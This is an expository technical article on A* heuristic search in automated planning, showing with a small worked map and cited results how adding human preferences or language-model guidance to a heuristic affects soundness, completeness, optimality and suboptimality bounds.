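# Human Preferences in a Planner's Search Heuristic: Which Formal Guarantees Survive

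## Heuristics, objectives and the guarantees of search

In artificial intelligence, automated planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a goal. Its uses include robotics, game playing, telephone routing and circuit board layout. Most planners work by search. They try out actions in a model of the world, record the situations that result, and stop when they find a sequence that reaches the goal.

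A planner's *objective* scores finished plans, usually by a cost that the planner should keep low. Its *heuristic* estimates the cost still to come from each situation along the way, and the planner uses this estimate to decide where to search next. People who work with a planner often have their own preferences about the result, such as keeping a robot to one corridor or leaving the noisy job until last. A designer can write such a preference into the objective, or leave the objective alone and write it into the heuristic. The second option changes no costs, but some of the planner's proven properties depend on the heuristic, so it can still affect those guarantees.

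### Planning as search in a graph

In classical planning, the simplest and best-studied setting, the effects of every action are certain and the planner knows the whole state. A *state* is the set of facts that hold at one moment. An *action* has a cost and preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it can happen, and it adds some facts and removes others. In a lift-control benchmark, for example, a passenger can board only when the lift is at the passenger's floor. Boarding removes the fact that the passenger is waiting there and adds the fact that the passenger is aboard. A *plan* is a sequence of actions, each possible when it is taken, that ends in a state where every goal fact holds. Its cost is the sum of its actions' costs. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) defines the setting this way for a planner whose guarantees come with machine-checked proofs.

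States and actions form a graph in which each state is a node and each action is an arc from the state before it to the state after it. The graph is usually too large to write down, so the planner begins at one state and generates neighbours as it goes. For a state n, g(n) is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to n. The heuristic h(n) estimates the least remaining cost from n to the goal. For a driver, h(n) could be the straight-line distance from city n to the destination. The true least remaining cost is h*(n), which is not available to the planner. The sum f(n) = g(n) + h(n) estimates the cost of the cheapest plan through n, and C* is the cost of the cheapest plan from the start to the goal.

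The best-known way of using these numbers is the algorithm A* (pronounced "A-star"), which Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, introduced. Dechter and Pearl (1985), in *Generalized Best-First Search Strategies and the Optimality of A\**, set it out in steps that amount to these:

1. Put the start state on the open list, the list of states that await exploration.
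2. If the open list is empty, report failure. Otherwise take from it the state with the smallest f, and let a goal state win any tie.
3. If that state is a goal, stop, and read off the plan by following pointers back to the start.
4. Otherwise explore the state: apply every action whose preconditions hold there, and give each resulting state its g, its f and a pointer back. New states go on the open list. If A* has found a cheaper way to a state it already knew, it updates the record, and if it had already explored that state, it puts the state back on the open list. This last move is *reopening*. Return to step 2.

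A robot has to get from a start S to a goal G on a map with four states. It can go from S to A at a cost of 4 or to B at a cost of 5. Reaching G costs a further 6 from A or 7 from B. The only two plans therefore cost 10 through A and 12 through B, so C* = 10. The heuristic values are h(S) = 9, h(A) = 5, h(B) = 6 and h(G) = 0, each one below the true remaining cost except at the goal. A* then runs as follows.

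| State taken from the open list | Open list afterwards, with f = g + h |
| --- | --- |
| S | A: 4 + 5 = 9; B: 5 + 6 = 11 |
| A | G, through A: 10 + 0 = 10; B: 11 |
| G | The search stops and returns S, A, G at a cost of 10 |

A* never explores B. It has found a path to B, but its estimate for any plan through B is 11, and it has already found a complete plan with a cost of 10. A* stops only when G reaches the front of the open list, not when G first appears there. If a search explored B first, G would first appear with a cost of 12, and a planner that stopped at that point would return that plan instead of the one with a cost of 10.

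### Why an admissible heuristic gives the cheapest plan

A heuristic is *admissible* if it never overestimates, meaning h(n) ≤ h*(n) at every state. Hart and colleagues proved that A* with an admissible heuristic returns a lowest-cost plan whenever a plan exists. Until A* stops, the open list holds some state n′ that lies on a lowest-cost plan and has its correct, lowest g, because the search has followed that plan only part of the way. Since h does not overestimate, f(n′) is at most C*. Suppose A* were about to return a plan that costs more than C*. The plan's goal state has h = 0, so its f is the full cost of the plan, which is above C* and therefore above f(n′). A* always selects the open state with the lowest f, so it would have selected n′ first.

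The same observation gives a lower bound on plan cost throughout the search. If the heuristic is admissible, the smallest f on the open list, f_min, never exceeds C*, so no plan can cost less than f_min. On the small map, f_min is 9 until A* explores A, and then 10. Anyone who interrupts a long search can compare f_min with the cost of the best plan found so far to see how much, at most, further search could reduce it.

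Admissibility is hard to check directly, because h*(n) depends on every plan from n. Consistency implies admissibility and can be checked one action at a time. A heuristic is *consistent* if it is zero at the goal and h(n) ≤ c + h(m) for every action of cost c that leads from n to m, so no action lowers the estimate by more than its cost. Over a whole plan, the estimate therefore falls by at most the plan's total cost. Since it ends at zero, its value at the start cannot exceed that total. The heuristic on the small map is consistent. For example, it falls from 9 to 5 between S and A, which equals the step's cost of 4.

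Hart and colleagues gave an example of an inconsistent heuristic. The start has h = 8, and a neighbour six units away has h = 1. The estimate at the start rules out any plan with a cost below 8, yet one step later the estimate allows a plan of cost 7. Consistency makes the search simpler and reduces computation, because A* has already found the lowest-cost path to a state by the time it explores it and never needs to reopen it. With a heuristic that is admissible but inconsistent, A* must be able to reopen states or it can miss the lowest-cost plan, and in the worst case the number of repeat explorations grows exponentially.

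Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, who invented A*, also proved that it explores no more states than any other algorithm that guarantees optimal plans from the same information. Their 1972 *Correction to "A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths"* said that this result did not need consistency, but Dechter and Pearl later showed that it does. So a change to the heuristic that breaks consistency can make the search take more effort even when the plan stays optimal.

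Overestimating still has advantages, which the 1968 paper described. On a road map with the goal x units east and y units north, the straight-line distance √(x² + y²) is admissible. The sum x + y is larger and easier to compute. A* will usually still find the shortest road with this sum, often after exploring fewer cities, but it is not guaranteed to find it.

### What an overseer can ask of a planner

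*Soundness* means that every plan the planner returns is executable and reaches the goal. Someone who has to approve plans wants at least this much, since an unsound plan can fail halfway and leave a robot in a state that nobody chose. The soundness of A* does not depend on the heuristic h, which affects only the choice in step 2. Step 4 creates every pointer, and only for an action whose preconditions hold. Step 3 returns a plan only after the goal test succeeds. Any plan A* returns is therefore a sequence of legal actions that ends at a goal, even if h is random or chosen maliciously.

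Pereira and colleagues wrote their planner in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and used it to check their proofs. Their soundness theorem covers any plan that A* returns with any heuristic, but their optimality theorem requires a heuristic that is admissible and zero at goals.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, rely on this independence. They had language models write heuristics as Python code, 25 for each family of planning tasks, and kept the best of each batch. Depending on the model, between 8.5% and 64.5% of the heuristics crashed on every training task. The plans that the search found were still valid, whereas plans that language models write directly may not be. Tuisov, Vernik and Shleyfman (2025), in *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics*, also use generated code to guide a search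 algorithm that is sound by itself.

Soundness, however, holds only relative to the action model. While testing their planner, Pereira and colleagues found a benchmark task whose initial state listed a floor tile as clear although a robot was standing on it. A second robot could therefore move onto the same tile, and a sound planner could have returned a plan that included this move. An overseer who cares about soundness should check the model and the goal test, and does not need to check the heuristic.

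*Completeness* means that the planner finds a plan whenever one exists, so an overseer can take a report of failure to mean that the goal is unreachable under the task's rules. Dechter and Pearl list among the basic properties of A* that, if a plan exists, the search ends for every h ≥ 0, admissible or not, even on an infinite graph. This holds because each action costs at least some fixed positive amount, so f grows without limit along an endless path. The open list, meanwhile, always holds a state on some existing plan whose f stays below a fixed ceiling, so the search eventually selects that state.

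The argument requires finite heuristic estimates because planners commonly discard states with infinite values. If the heuristic wrongly marks a state as a dead end, the planner can miss the only plan. Completeness also assumes unlimited time and memory, so failing to find a plan in five minutes is little evidence that none exists.

*Optimality* means that the returned plan costs exactly C*. A *suboptimality bound* w is the weaker guarantee that the plan costs at most w × C*. On the small map, a bound of 1.2 permits the plan through B and a bound of 1.1 does not. For an overseer, the bound limits how much everything else that might influence the planner, including other people's preferences, can add to the plan's cost. Unlike soundness, the bound depends on the heuristic. The standard way to obtain one is weighted A*, which multiplies an admissible heuristic by w.

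*Plan predictability* is how far someone who knows the objective but not the heuristic can foretell the plan. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, trace many failures of automated systems to "automation surprises", in which the machine is about to do one thing and its operator believes it will do another. They measure the predictability of a plan by the probability that an observer who knows the start and the goal would infer it. Their observer expects cheap plans to be more likely than dear ones:

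P(plan) = e^(−β × cost of the plan) / (the sum of e^(−β × cost) over all plans)

Here β is the strength of that expectation. With β = 1, an observer of the small map would give the route through A a probability of 0.88 and the route through B 0.12. The formula describes real people fairly well, at least on simple tasks. In an online experiment, 200 participants guessed the order in which a robot would visit the remaining targets, and their success rate correlated with the model's predictions at r = 0.87.

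A planner that always returns the lowest-cost plan is therefore easy to predict when there is only one such plan. If the step from B to G cost 5 instead of 7, both routes would cost 10, the observer would consider them equally likely, and the planner's choice would depend on its heuristic or tie-breaking rule. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) distinguish explicability from predictability in *Explicability?*. A plan is explicable if the observer could have expected it, and predictable only if few other plans fit the observer's expectations equally well.

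*Effort predictability* is how well one can predict the time and memory a search will use. It matters when a late plan is useless or the machine has other work to do. For A* with an admissible heuristic, Dechter and Pearl's list contains most of what is needed to predict effort. The search must explore every open state whose f is below C*, never explores one whose f is above C*, and may or may not explore those whose f equals C*. Computing f requires the heuristic, so knowing only the objective helps little.

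Pereira and colleagues show how large the effect can be. They ran five planner configurations on 1,170 tasks, with a limit of 300 seconds per run. All five had the same objective and used admissible heuristics. When several configurations solved the same task, their plans had the same cost. The number of tasks solved ranged from 162, with a heuristic that carried almost no information, to 348, with heuristics that a language model had written and proved admissible.

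### A preference in the objective

Suppose a person prefers the route through B. The direct way to act on this preference is to change the objective by adding a penalty to the step from S to A. A penalty of 1 raises the cost of the route through A to 11, which is still below 12, so the optimal plan doesn't change. A penalty of 2 makes the two routes tie, and any larger penalty makes the route through B optimal. With a penalty of 3, A* explores S and then B, and returns S, B, G at a cost of 12.

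All the proofs still hold for the new objective. Charges can only raise the true remaining costs, so an admissible heuristic stays admissible. The planner returns the plan with the lowest total cost, including the charge, and anyone who can read the new objective can predict the result. Setting the charge is difficult because the person has to say how much extra cost the preferred route is worth, and the threshold of 2 applies only to this map. On a map where the route through B costs 15, a charge of 3 would not change the planner's choice.

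Some planners make the person's preferences the whole objective. *Specifying and computing preferred plans* (Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith, 2011) presents PPLAN, which ranks plans by a formula in which the user scores alternatives from 0 (ideal) to 1. In the paper's running example, Claire is hungry and gives spaghetti a 0, pizza a 0.4 and crêpes a 0.5. Cooking crêpes from what is in the kitchen, eating them and washing up takes three actions and scores 0.5. Driving to the shop for ingredients, driving home, cooking spaghetti and eating it takes five actions and scores 0, so the longer plan ranks higher.

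PPLAN scores an unfinished plan optimistically, assuming that every preference that can still be satisfied will be. This score is never worse than the finished plan's score, so it serves as an admissible heuristic. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that PPLAN returns the best plan of at most k actions, as ranked by the user's preferences, or correctly reports that no plan of that length exists. The limit k is needed because the objective does not penalize actions. The usual argument for completeness requires f to grow along infinite paths, but without the limit, PPLAN could forever follow a sequence of actions that keeps every preference satisfiable and never reaches the goal.

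Other planners add preferences to an ordinary cost. In Kamale, Yu and Vasile (2025), *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction*, a robot minimises travel cost plus penalties the user sets for accepting substitutes. If the supermarket cannot supply bread and ice cream, the robot may fetch the bread from a bakery (penalty 5), fetch the ice cream from another shop (penalty 7) or skip the ice cream (penalty 12). *Configuration Migration Planning through Decoupled Modeling and Searching* (2026) handles the order of system updates in the same way. A plan that violates a preferred order remains safe but incurs a penalty.

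Whether the planner finds the optimum under the user's ranking still depends on the heuristic. To speed up the search, Kamale and colleagues guide it with a scaled-up estimate of the distance to finishing the task, which can exceed the true distance. The stopping test guarantees that every path returned satisfies the task, in its relaxed form where necessary, but the path may not be optimal. On a map of New York City's roads with 378,040 nodes, the path for one task had a cost of 28,996 both without a heuristic and with a scaling factor of 500. With a factor of 800, the search explored 460,877 states instead of 1.64 million, and the cost rose 16% to 33,654. In one of their smaller tests, the planner chose a substitute that the user liked less, at an extra cost of 16, although the objective ranked the alternatives correctly.

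The designer can instead leave every cost unchanged and change only h. The designer adds to the heuristic a *preference term* p(n), an amount that makes a state look worse or better according to what a person prefers, and the planner explores states in order of g(n) + h(n) + p(n). This keeps the objective and the preference separate as long as the planner searches all the way to the goal. A planner that stops earlier and judges unfinished plans by their heuristic values in effect makes h part of its objective. On the small map, the two plans still cost 10 and 12, and C* is still 10. If the search now returns the route through B, that plan costs 20% more than the optimum, and an observer who knew only the objective, with β = 1, would have put the odds against it at about seven to one.

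## Adding a preference to the heuristic: how much plan cost can rise

On the small map, a preference in the heuristic can at worst lead the planner to the only other plan, which costs 12 instead of 10. Larger maps have many plans, some with much higher costs, and an overseer would like to know the worst case before the search starts. For A* with the heuristic h′ = h + p, the extra cost has a provable limit that depends on how far h′ rises above the true remaining cost h*.

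### The limit and its proof

Until A* stops, the open list holds some state n that lies on a cheapest plan and has its lowest possible g. The proof starts from this fact, as does the proof that A* finds the cheapest plan. The fact holds for any heuristic as long as A* reopens states, so adding p does not affect it.

Suppose A* is about to return a plan of cost C. The goal state at the end of that plan has f = C + h′(goal), and A* has picked it ahead of n, so

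C + h′(goal) ≤ g(n) + h′(n)

Because n lies on a cheapest plan and has its lowest g, g(n) + h*(n) = C*. Replacing g(n) with C* − h*(n) gives

C ≤ C* + [h′(n) − h*(n)] − h′(goal)

The excess cost is therefore at most the overestimate at a single state, minus the heuristic value at the goal, which is normally zero.

If the preference never raises the heuristic more than a fixed amount δ above the true remaining cost, so that h′ ≤ h* + δ, the plan costs at most C* + δ. This additive bound goes back to *The heuristic search under conditions of error* (Harris, 1974). *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\** (Futuhi and Sturtevant, 2025) proves the sharper form derived above, which requires this inequality only at states on a cheapest path.

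A percentage limit works the same way. If h′ ≤ w × h*, then g(n) + h′(n) ≤ g(n) + w × h*(n) ≤ w × (g(n) + h*(n)) = w × C*. The best-known example is weighted A*, which Ira Pohl introduced in 1970. It ranks states by g + w × h for an admissible h, which is A* with the preference term p(n) = (w − 1) × h(n), a preference for states that look close to the goal. *Bidirectional Bounded-Suboptimal Heuristic Search with Consistent Heuristics* (Shperberg, Morad and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to searches that start from both ends and meet. An overseer can also combine the two kinds of limit and allow, say, 5% plus 3 units. *Using Alternative Suboptimality Bounds in Heuristic Search* (2013) covers such rules in general.

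So far p has been a penalty. A negative p is a bonus. Lowering an admissible heuristic leaves it admissible, so bonuses on other states can't raise the plan's cost as long as the goal's value stays zero. If B gets a bonus of 100 on the small map, A* explores B first and finds the plan of cost 12. But A is still in the queue with f = 9, so A* explores it too and returns the plan of cost 10. The bonus's only effect is one extra exploration. To change the plan, a designer has to penalize the disliked route.

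A bonus at the goal can raise the cost of the plan A* returns. Suppose the state records which way the robot came, so that arriving through A and arriving through B are different goal states. If B and its goal state both get a bonus of 4, B has f = 7 and its goal state has f = 12 − 4 = 8, both lower than the 9 at A. A* stops at B's goal state and returns the plan of cost 12. With h′(goal) = −4, the formula's limit on plan cost rises from 10 to 14.

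### Four penalties on the small map

The person in the running example wants the route through B, so the designer adds a penalty p(A) to the heuristic value of A. Here h(A) = 5 and h*(A) = 6.

| p(A) | f(A) | Overestimate at A | Limit on plan cost | Plan returned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | through A, cost 10 |
| 2 | 11 | 1 | 11 | through A, cost 10 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | 12 | depends on the tie-breaking rule |
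| 4 | 13 | 3 | 13 | through B, cost 12 |

A penalty of 1 raises h(A) to h*(A), so the heuristic stays admissible. A penalty of 2 makes it overestimate by 1, which limits the returned plan's cost to 11. Since the only plan above 10 costs 12, the planner has to return the lowest-cost plan even if it explores B first.

With a penalty of 3, A* explores B and adds the goal to the open list with f = 12, the same value as A, which is already on the list. If ties go to goal states, A* returns the plan through B, but under the opposite rule it explores A and returns the plan of cost 10. A penalty of 4 removes the tie, and A* returns the plan through B without exploring A.

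At p(A) = 100 the limit is 109, but the planner still returns a plan of cost 12 because no plan on this map costs more. If the route through B cost 108 and h(B) stayed at 6, the planner would return that route.

When the designer put the penalty into the objective, a penalty of 2 was enough to make the two routes tie. In the heuristic it takes 3, because h(A) is 1 too low and the penalty must first make up that difference. With h(A) = 0 it would take 8. The strength of a preference therefore depends on the heuristic's error at each state, and that error is rarely known. Plans also become harder to predict, because two planners with the same objective and the same p can return different plans if their original heuristics differ.

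Penalties in the objective also add up along a plan, unlike penalties in the heuristic. Suppose the lowest-cost plan passes through ten disliked rooms. A penalty of 1 per room in the objective adds 10 to that plan's cost. The same penalty in the heuristic can raise the cost of the returned plan by at most 1, because the limit depends on the overestimate at only one state.

### Capping the preference

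Overestimates matter only at states on a cheapest plan, and if there are several cheapest plans, it is enough for the heuristic to behave well along one of them. On the small map, a penalty of 1,000 on B does no harm. An overseer rarely knows which states these are or what h* is at any of them, but can still cap p:

- If h is admissible, p is zero at the goal and p(n) ≤ δ everywhere else, then h′ ≤ h* + δ and the plan costs at most C* + δ.
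- If h is admissible and p(n) ≤ (w − 1) × h(n) everywhere, then h′ ≤ w × h ≤ w × h* and the plan costs at most w × C*.

Both conditions use only numbers the planner already computes, so it can enforce them by lowering p to the cap whenever p exceeds it, wherever p came from. The percentage cap shrinks with h and leaves little room for preferences about the last few steps, while the fixed cap is the same everywhere.

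Either cap can be stricter than necessary. For example, an overseer who accepts a plan cost of 12 on the small map would set δ = 2. That rules out the penalty of 3, even though it never leads to a plan that costs more than 12.

The limits are also often loose. *Error Analysis and Correction for Weighted A\*'s Suboptimality (Extended Version)* (2019) notes that researchers widely believe this of weighted A\* but have published little data on it. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Avoiding Reopenings in Best First Suboptimal Search*, Chen and Sturtevant (2021) ran weighted A\* on 100 standard instances of the 15-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle. As w rose from 1.5 to 10, the average number of explored states fell from 273,101 to 3,758. The average solution roughly doubled in length, from 56 moves to 119, while the permitted length grew almost sevenfold.

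After the search, the planner can often compute a tighter bound. With p(A) = 4, A* stops while A is still on the open list, so the lower bound f_min, computed with the original h, is 9. The plan of cost 12 therefore costs at most 1.33 times as much as the best one, and the true ratio is 1.2. The 2019 paper on weighted A* likewise computes a bound from the cost of the finished plan and other information available only after the search.

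### What happens without reopening

The limits so far assume that A* reopens states, and a preference tends to make reopening more frequent. With p(A) = 4, the estimate falls from 9 at A to 0 at the goal over a step that costs 6, so h′ is inconsistent. A* always returns a lowest-cost plan when its heuristic is consistent, so any preference that makes it return a higher-cost plan must make the heuristic inconsistent.

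The exponential worst case for reopening comes from graphs that Alberto Martelli constructed in 1977. Valenzano, Sturtevant and Schaeffer (2014), in *Worst-Case Solution Quality Analysis When Not Re-Expanding Nodes in Best-First Search*, note that some variants of A* keep the plan optimal and cut the number of explorations to roughly the square of the number of states. They also cite a later result that the exponential case requires step costs that grow exponentially, so it is unlikely on an ordinary road map.

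Reopening can add a lot of work even in less extreme cases. Valenzano and colleagues ran weighted A* on 35,360 route-finding problems on grid maps with random obstacles in 40% of the cells. The heuristic was consistent before they multiplied it by w. The table shows the number of explorations as a percentage of the number for plain A*.

| Weight w | With reopening | Share of these that were repeats | Without reopening |
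| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 86% | 16% | 74% |
| 2 | 152% | 65% | 56% |
| 5 | 317% | 90% | 33% |
| 10 | 328% | 91% | 30% |

At a weight of 10, the search visited only 30% as many different states as plain A*, but it reopened them so often that it did more than three times as much work. Many planners therefore do not reopen states. Without reopening, the search is still complete in a finite state space, but the limit on plan cost changes.

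Valenzano and colleagues define the *inconsistency* of a step as the amount by which the drop in the heuristic exceeds the step's cost. For a step of cost c from n to m, this is h′(n) − h′(m) − c, or zero if that is negative. They prove that a search without reopening returns a plan costing at most C* plus the total inconsistency along a least-cost plan, not counting the first step.

The proof again considers a state n that lies on an optimal plan and is on the open list when the search stops. Without reopening, g(n) may be too high, so the excess cost is at most the error in g(n) plus the overestimate at n. The total inconsistency on the steps from n to the goal is at least as large as the overestimate, because the heuristic must fall from h′(n) to zero over those steps and their costs account for only h*(n) of the fall. The total inconsistency on the steps before n is at least as large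 as the error in g(n). The search explores a state on the optimal plan too early only when an earlier state on that plan is on the open list with an f at least as high, and the heuristic must then fall by more than the cost of the steps between the two. The bound leaves out the first step because the search always explores the start first, which gives the next state on the plan its correct g.

Without reopening, penalties can therefore add up. Suppose again that there are ten disliked rooms, each with a penalty of 1, that h is exact along the optimal plan, and that a neutral room follows each disliked one. Each exit from a disliked room has an inconsistency of 1, for a total of 10, so the limit is C* + 10 without reopening, compared with C* + 1 with reopening. If the ten disliked rooms were side by side, the plan would leave the disliked area only once, and the limit would be C* + 1 in both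 cases.

Valenzano and colleagues show that the bound is tight. For any path and any heuristic values along it, they can build a graph around the path on which the returned plan's cost comes as close to the bound as they like. This holds even for admissible heuristics, which never overestimate. In one of their examples with such a heuristic, the cheapest plan has six steps of cost 1, but a search without reopening returns a plan that costs almost 12. In the worst case, plan cost grows with the square of C*.

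Plan costs rose much less on the grid maps. At a weight of 10, plans cost 12% more than the optimum with reopening and 18% more without it, while the inconsistency bound allowed 475%. Most maps lack the precisely placed expensive shortcuts that the worst case requires. But these measurements are for weighted A*, and a person's preferences could be distributed over a map quite differently.

### When reopening is unnecessary

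Weighted A* with a consistent h is a special case, because it stays within w × C* even if it never reopens a state. Chen and Sturtevant (2019), in *Conditions for Avoiding Node Re-expansions in Bounded Suboptimal Search*, asked which other ways of ranking states have this property. They considered any ranking function Φ(h, g), where weighted A* corresponds to Φ = h + g/w, and proved that four conditions are sufficient when h is consistent:

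- Φ rises when either h or g rises.
- Of two states with the same g + h, Φ does not favour the one with the larger h.
- A goal reached at cost w × t ranks level with a state that has g = 0 and h = t.
- Φ does not rise too steeply when g and h grow together.

Under these conditions, when weighted A* first explores a state, the path it has found to that state costs at most w times the minimum. This includes the goal, so the finished plan is within the same limit.

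Their 2021 paper extends the analysis to other limits. It also shows that, given a few basic assumptions about Φ, no ranking function can guarantee a preset limit on every task with an inconsistent heuristic unless the search reopens states. The bound of Valenzano and colleagues still applies to such tasks, but its size depends on the preference, so an overseer cannot set it in advance without also controlling how p varies from state to state.

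A designer can avoid this by choosing p so that h + p is consistent and then multiplying the sum by w. On the small map, the values h′(S) = 5, h′(A) = 6, h′(B) = 0 and h′(G) = 0 are consistent and favour B as strongly as possible. With w = 1.5, A has f = 4 + 9 = 13 and B has f = 5, so the planner explores B first, finds the goal at a cost of 12 and returns that plan. The cost is below the limit of 15, and the guarantee holds without reopening. With the original heuristic and the same weight, the planner would have returned the plan through A.

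For overseers who prefer a fixed limit γ on extra cost, Chen and Sturtevant give a ranking function that works like weighted A* until the path reaches a chosen cost and like plain A* after that. With a consistent heuristic, the plan costs at most C* + γ and the search does not need to reopen states. On maps from the video game *Dragon Age: Origins* with γ = 256, it explored 368 states on average, compared with 1,078 for an earlier method that reopens states.

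### Waypoints from language models

Some recent planners add uncapped guidance from a language model to the heuristic. The model is given a description of the map and generates waypoints, and the planner adds the estimated distance to the next waypoint to h. The waypoints are meant to mark a short route, so they serve the same aim as the objective. A person's preferences may conflict with the objective, so the small increases in plan cost in these experiments probably understate how much such preferences could raise it.

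*LLM-Aided A\* Search in Non-Geometric Network Graphs* (Alabbasi, Ghourab and Alhussein, 2026) tested the idea on road networks and artificial networks with up to 2,000 nodes, where every step costs 1. The model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, received the list of connections and, in the better version, the heuristic values too. The planner explored about 50% fewer states than A*. On road networks with 1,000 nodes, the average number of explored states fell from 76.4 to 39.2, and the average plan became 0.34 to 0.66 steps longer, depending on the prompt. Greedy search, which ignores g and ranks states by h alone, explored 45% fewer states than A*, but its plans were 3.92 steps longer. With 12 waypoints instead of 5, the LLM-aided planner's reduction in explored states on 1,000-node networks dropped from 52% to 17%.

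Alabbasi and colleagues note that the sum is no longer admissible and leave proving a limit to future work, but the argument from the start of this section gives a rough one. Their planner reopens states and re-ranks the open list whenever the waypoint changes, so C + h′(goal) ≤ g(n) + h′(n) holds when it stops. Here, h′(goal) is the estimated distance from the goal to the current waypoint. Their distance estimates satisfy the triangle inequality, so the estimate from n to the waypoint exceeds the estimate from the goal to the waypoint by at most h(n). This gives C ≤ g(n) + 2h(n) ≤ 2C*, so the plan costs at most twice the optimum, whatever the waypoints.

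*MMP-A\** (Ha, Ta and colleagues, 2026) reduces the weight of its guidance as the planner reaches more waypoints. A language model proposes the waypoints, and a second model that can read images removes the ones near walls or in dead ends. The planner multiplies the waypoint term by α^k, where k is the number of waypoints reached so far and α = 0.7, so after five waypoints the term has 17% of its original weight.

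Ha and colleagues prove that their heuristic exceeds h* by at most α^k × D, where D is the largest distance on the map, and describe this as bounded suboptimality. However, the proof bounds only the heuristic, not the cost of the plan. Their algorithm never reopens a state it has explored, so the overestimate at one state doesn't limit how far the plan's cost can exceed the optimum. The guidance also fades only when the search reaches waypoints. If the search never reaches the first one, k stays at zero and the guidance term keeps its full weight.

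In tests on 200 maze-like maps, the plans were still only about 2% longer than the optimum. Search effort varied much more. Depending on the pair of models, the planner needed between 81% and 181% as many operations as plain A*, and the smallest language model slowed the search in every pairing. All the plans were valid, but when the same models generated whole paths without the planner, fewer than 10% of those paths avoided the obstacles.

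### Heuristics trained not to overestimate

A trained neural network can also serve as a heuristic, and its errors act like an unintended preference term. Futuhi and Sturtevant tried to train networks that hardly ever overestimate, by penalizing overestimates more than underestimates. They tested this on the Rubik's Cube by training networks to reproduce *pattern databases*, tables of exact distances for a simplified puzzle, such as the cube's eight corners alone. A distance in the simplified puzzle never exceeds the distance in the full one, so these tables are admissible heuristics.

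Depending on the table, the networks overestimated between 3 in 10 million and 9 in 100,000 entries, compared with between 0.2% and 15% under a standard training penalty. For the corner table, the network matched the original's average value of 8.76, while a conventionally compressed table of about the same size averaged 6.84. The network also halved the number of states that the search generated. But even the best rate leaves about 26 overestimated entries among the table's 88 million, and each entry stands for some 490 billion positions of the full cube. If one of these positions lies on the lowest-cost path, the search is no longer guaranteed to find an optimal plan, although the limit based on the size of the overestimate still holds.

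Futuhi and Sturtevant also prove a guarantee for tasks outside the training set, assuming they come from the same distribution as the training tasks. With high probability over the choice of training tasks, the average excess cost on new tasks is at most the sum of two terms. The first is the largest overestimate on the cheapest path, averaged over the training tasks. The second shrinks as the number of training tasks grows. Because the guarantee only bounds an average, it is of little use to an overseer who has to approve one particular plan.

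Sahay (2026), in *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search*, corrects the network after training. Subtracting δ, the largest overestimate at any state, from every estimate and then taking the maximum of the result and a known admissible heuristic provably gives an admissible heuristic. Finding δ would mean checking every state, so Sahay uses the largest overestimate in a sample instead. The test runs showed no violations, which is evidence about states like those in the sample but doesn't prove admissibility for the rest. The corrected networks reduced the number of explored states by 83% on a 2×2 Rubik's Cube, where the hand-made heuristic was zero, but by only 1.9% on the 8-puzzle, where it was already good.

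The correction works only because the floor keeps the goal's heuristic value at zero. Futuhi and Sturtevant prove that A* behaves identically with two heuristics if the differences in value between states are the same, so subtracting δ from every state's value, including the goal's, would not change the search.

An overseer could treat a preference in the same way, but the preference would then no longer affect plan cost. With p(A) = 4 on the small map, subtracting 4 from the heuristic value of every state except the goal leaves h′(A) = 5 and h′(B) = 2, which makes the heuristic admissible again. The preference still affects the search order, so A* explores B first, but it then explores A and returns the plan of cost 10.

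## Advice that decides the order or removes options: when a planner misses a solution

A large preference can greatly increase the cost of the plan that A* returns, but it seldom stops A* from finding one. A planner can lose completeness, and so miss a solution, if it ignores the cost of the path so far or if a person's advice removes options instead of postponing them.

### Why A* still finds a plan

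On a finite graph, the order of exploration cannot make a planner miss a solution, provided the planner keeps each discovered state on an open list until exploring it (Valenzano and Xie, 2016, *On the Completeness of Best-First Search Variants That Use Random Exploration*). This guarantee can fail on infinite graphs, which arise when a state includes a counter without an upper limit, such as the hours elapsed.

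The usual theorem for infinite graphs assumes that h is never negative, as Stein, Lettmann and Hagen (2021) do in their lecture notes on search. Preferences can include bonuses that make h′ = h + p negative, so a slightly more general version is useful here. If a plan exists, A* with h′ finds one under four conditions:

- Every state has finitely many successors.
- Every action costs at least c, a fixed number above zero.
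- h′ never falls below some fixed number −b.
- h′ is finite at every state along at least one plan.

The proof uses a plan that meets the fourth condition. Each state on the plan has a sum, h′ plus the cost of reaching that state along the plan, and K is the largest of these sums. Because A* reopens states, until it stops, the open list always holds some state on this plan whose g is no higher than the cost of reaching it along the plan. That state has f ≤ K, so A* never explores a state with f above K.

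A path of d steps costs at least d × c, so the state at its end has f ≥ d × c − b. A* therefore never explores a state along a path of more than (K + b)/c steps. Every state has finitely many successors, so only finitely many paths are that short, and A* explores along each path at most once. The search must therefore stop, and since the open list is never empty before then, it stops with a plan.

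Suppose the small map also has an endless one-way corridor that starts at S. Its rooms R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on are one unit apart, and none of them leads to the goal or back. Someone likes the corridor, especially the rooms farther along, so the designer sets h′(Rᵢ) = 1 + 1/i, which gives 2, 1.5, 1.33 and so on. A* ranks room i at i + 1 + 1/i, explores eight rooms and then returns the plan through A at a cost of 10. If the designer subtracts a further bonus of 100 from h′ for every room, A* explores 108 rooms and returns the same plan.

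The bonus makes A* miss the solution only if it grows as fast as the path cost. If it grows by 1 with each room, f never rises above 2 in the corridor, and A* keeps expanding rooms there forever. The same happens if the steps cost ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, because the path cost never reaches 1. Dechter and Pearl proved the general rule that covers both cases: a best-first search is complete if there is no infinite path along which the ranking value stays below a fixed bound.

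### Greedy search can follow a preference forever

Planners often use *greedy best-first search*, which ignores g, when finding a plan quickly matters more than its cost. In the corridor, every room has an h′ of at most 2, while A has 5 and B has 6, so greedy search explores R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on, and never returns to A.

Capping the preference would not prevent this. The true remaining cost from every room in the corridor is infinite, so h′ is admissible there, and A* with the same numbers finds the cheapest plan. The failure comes from ignoring g, which is the only part of f that grows as the search goes deeper.

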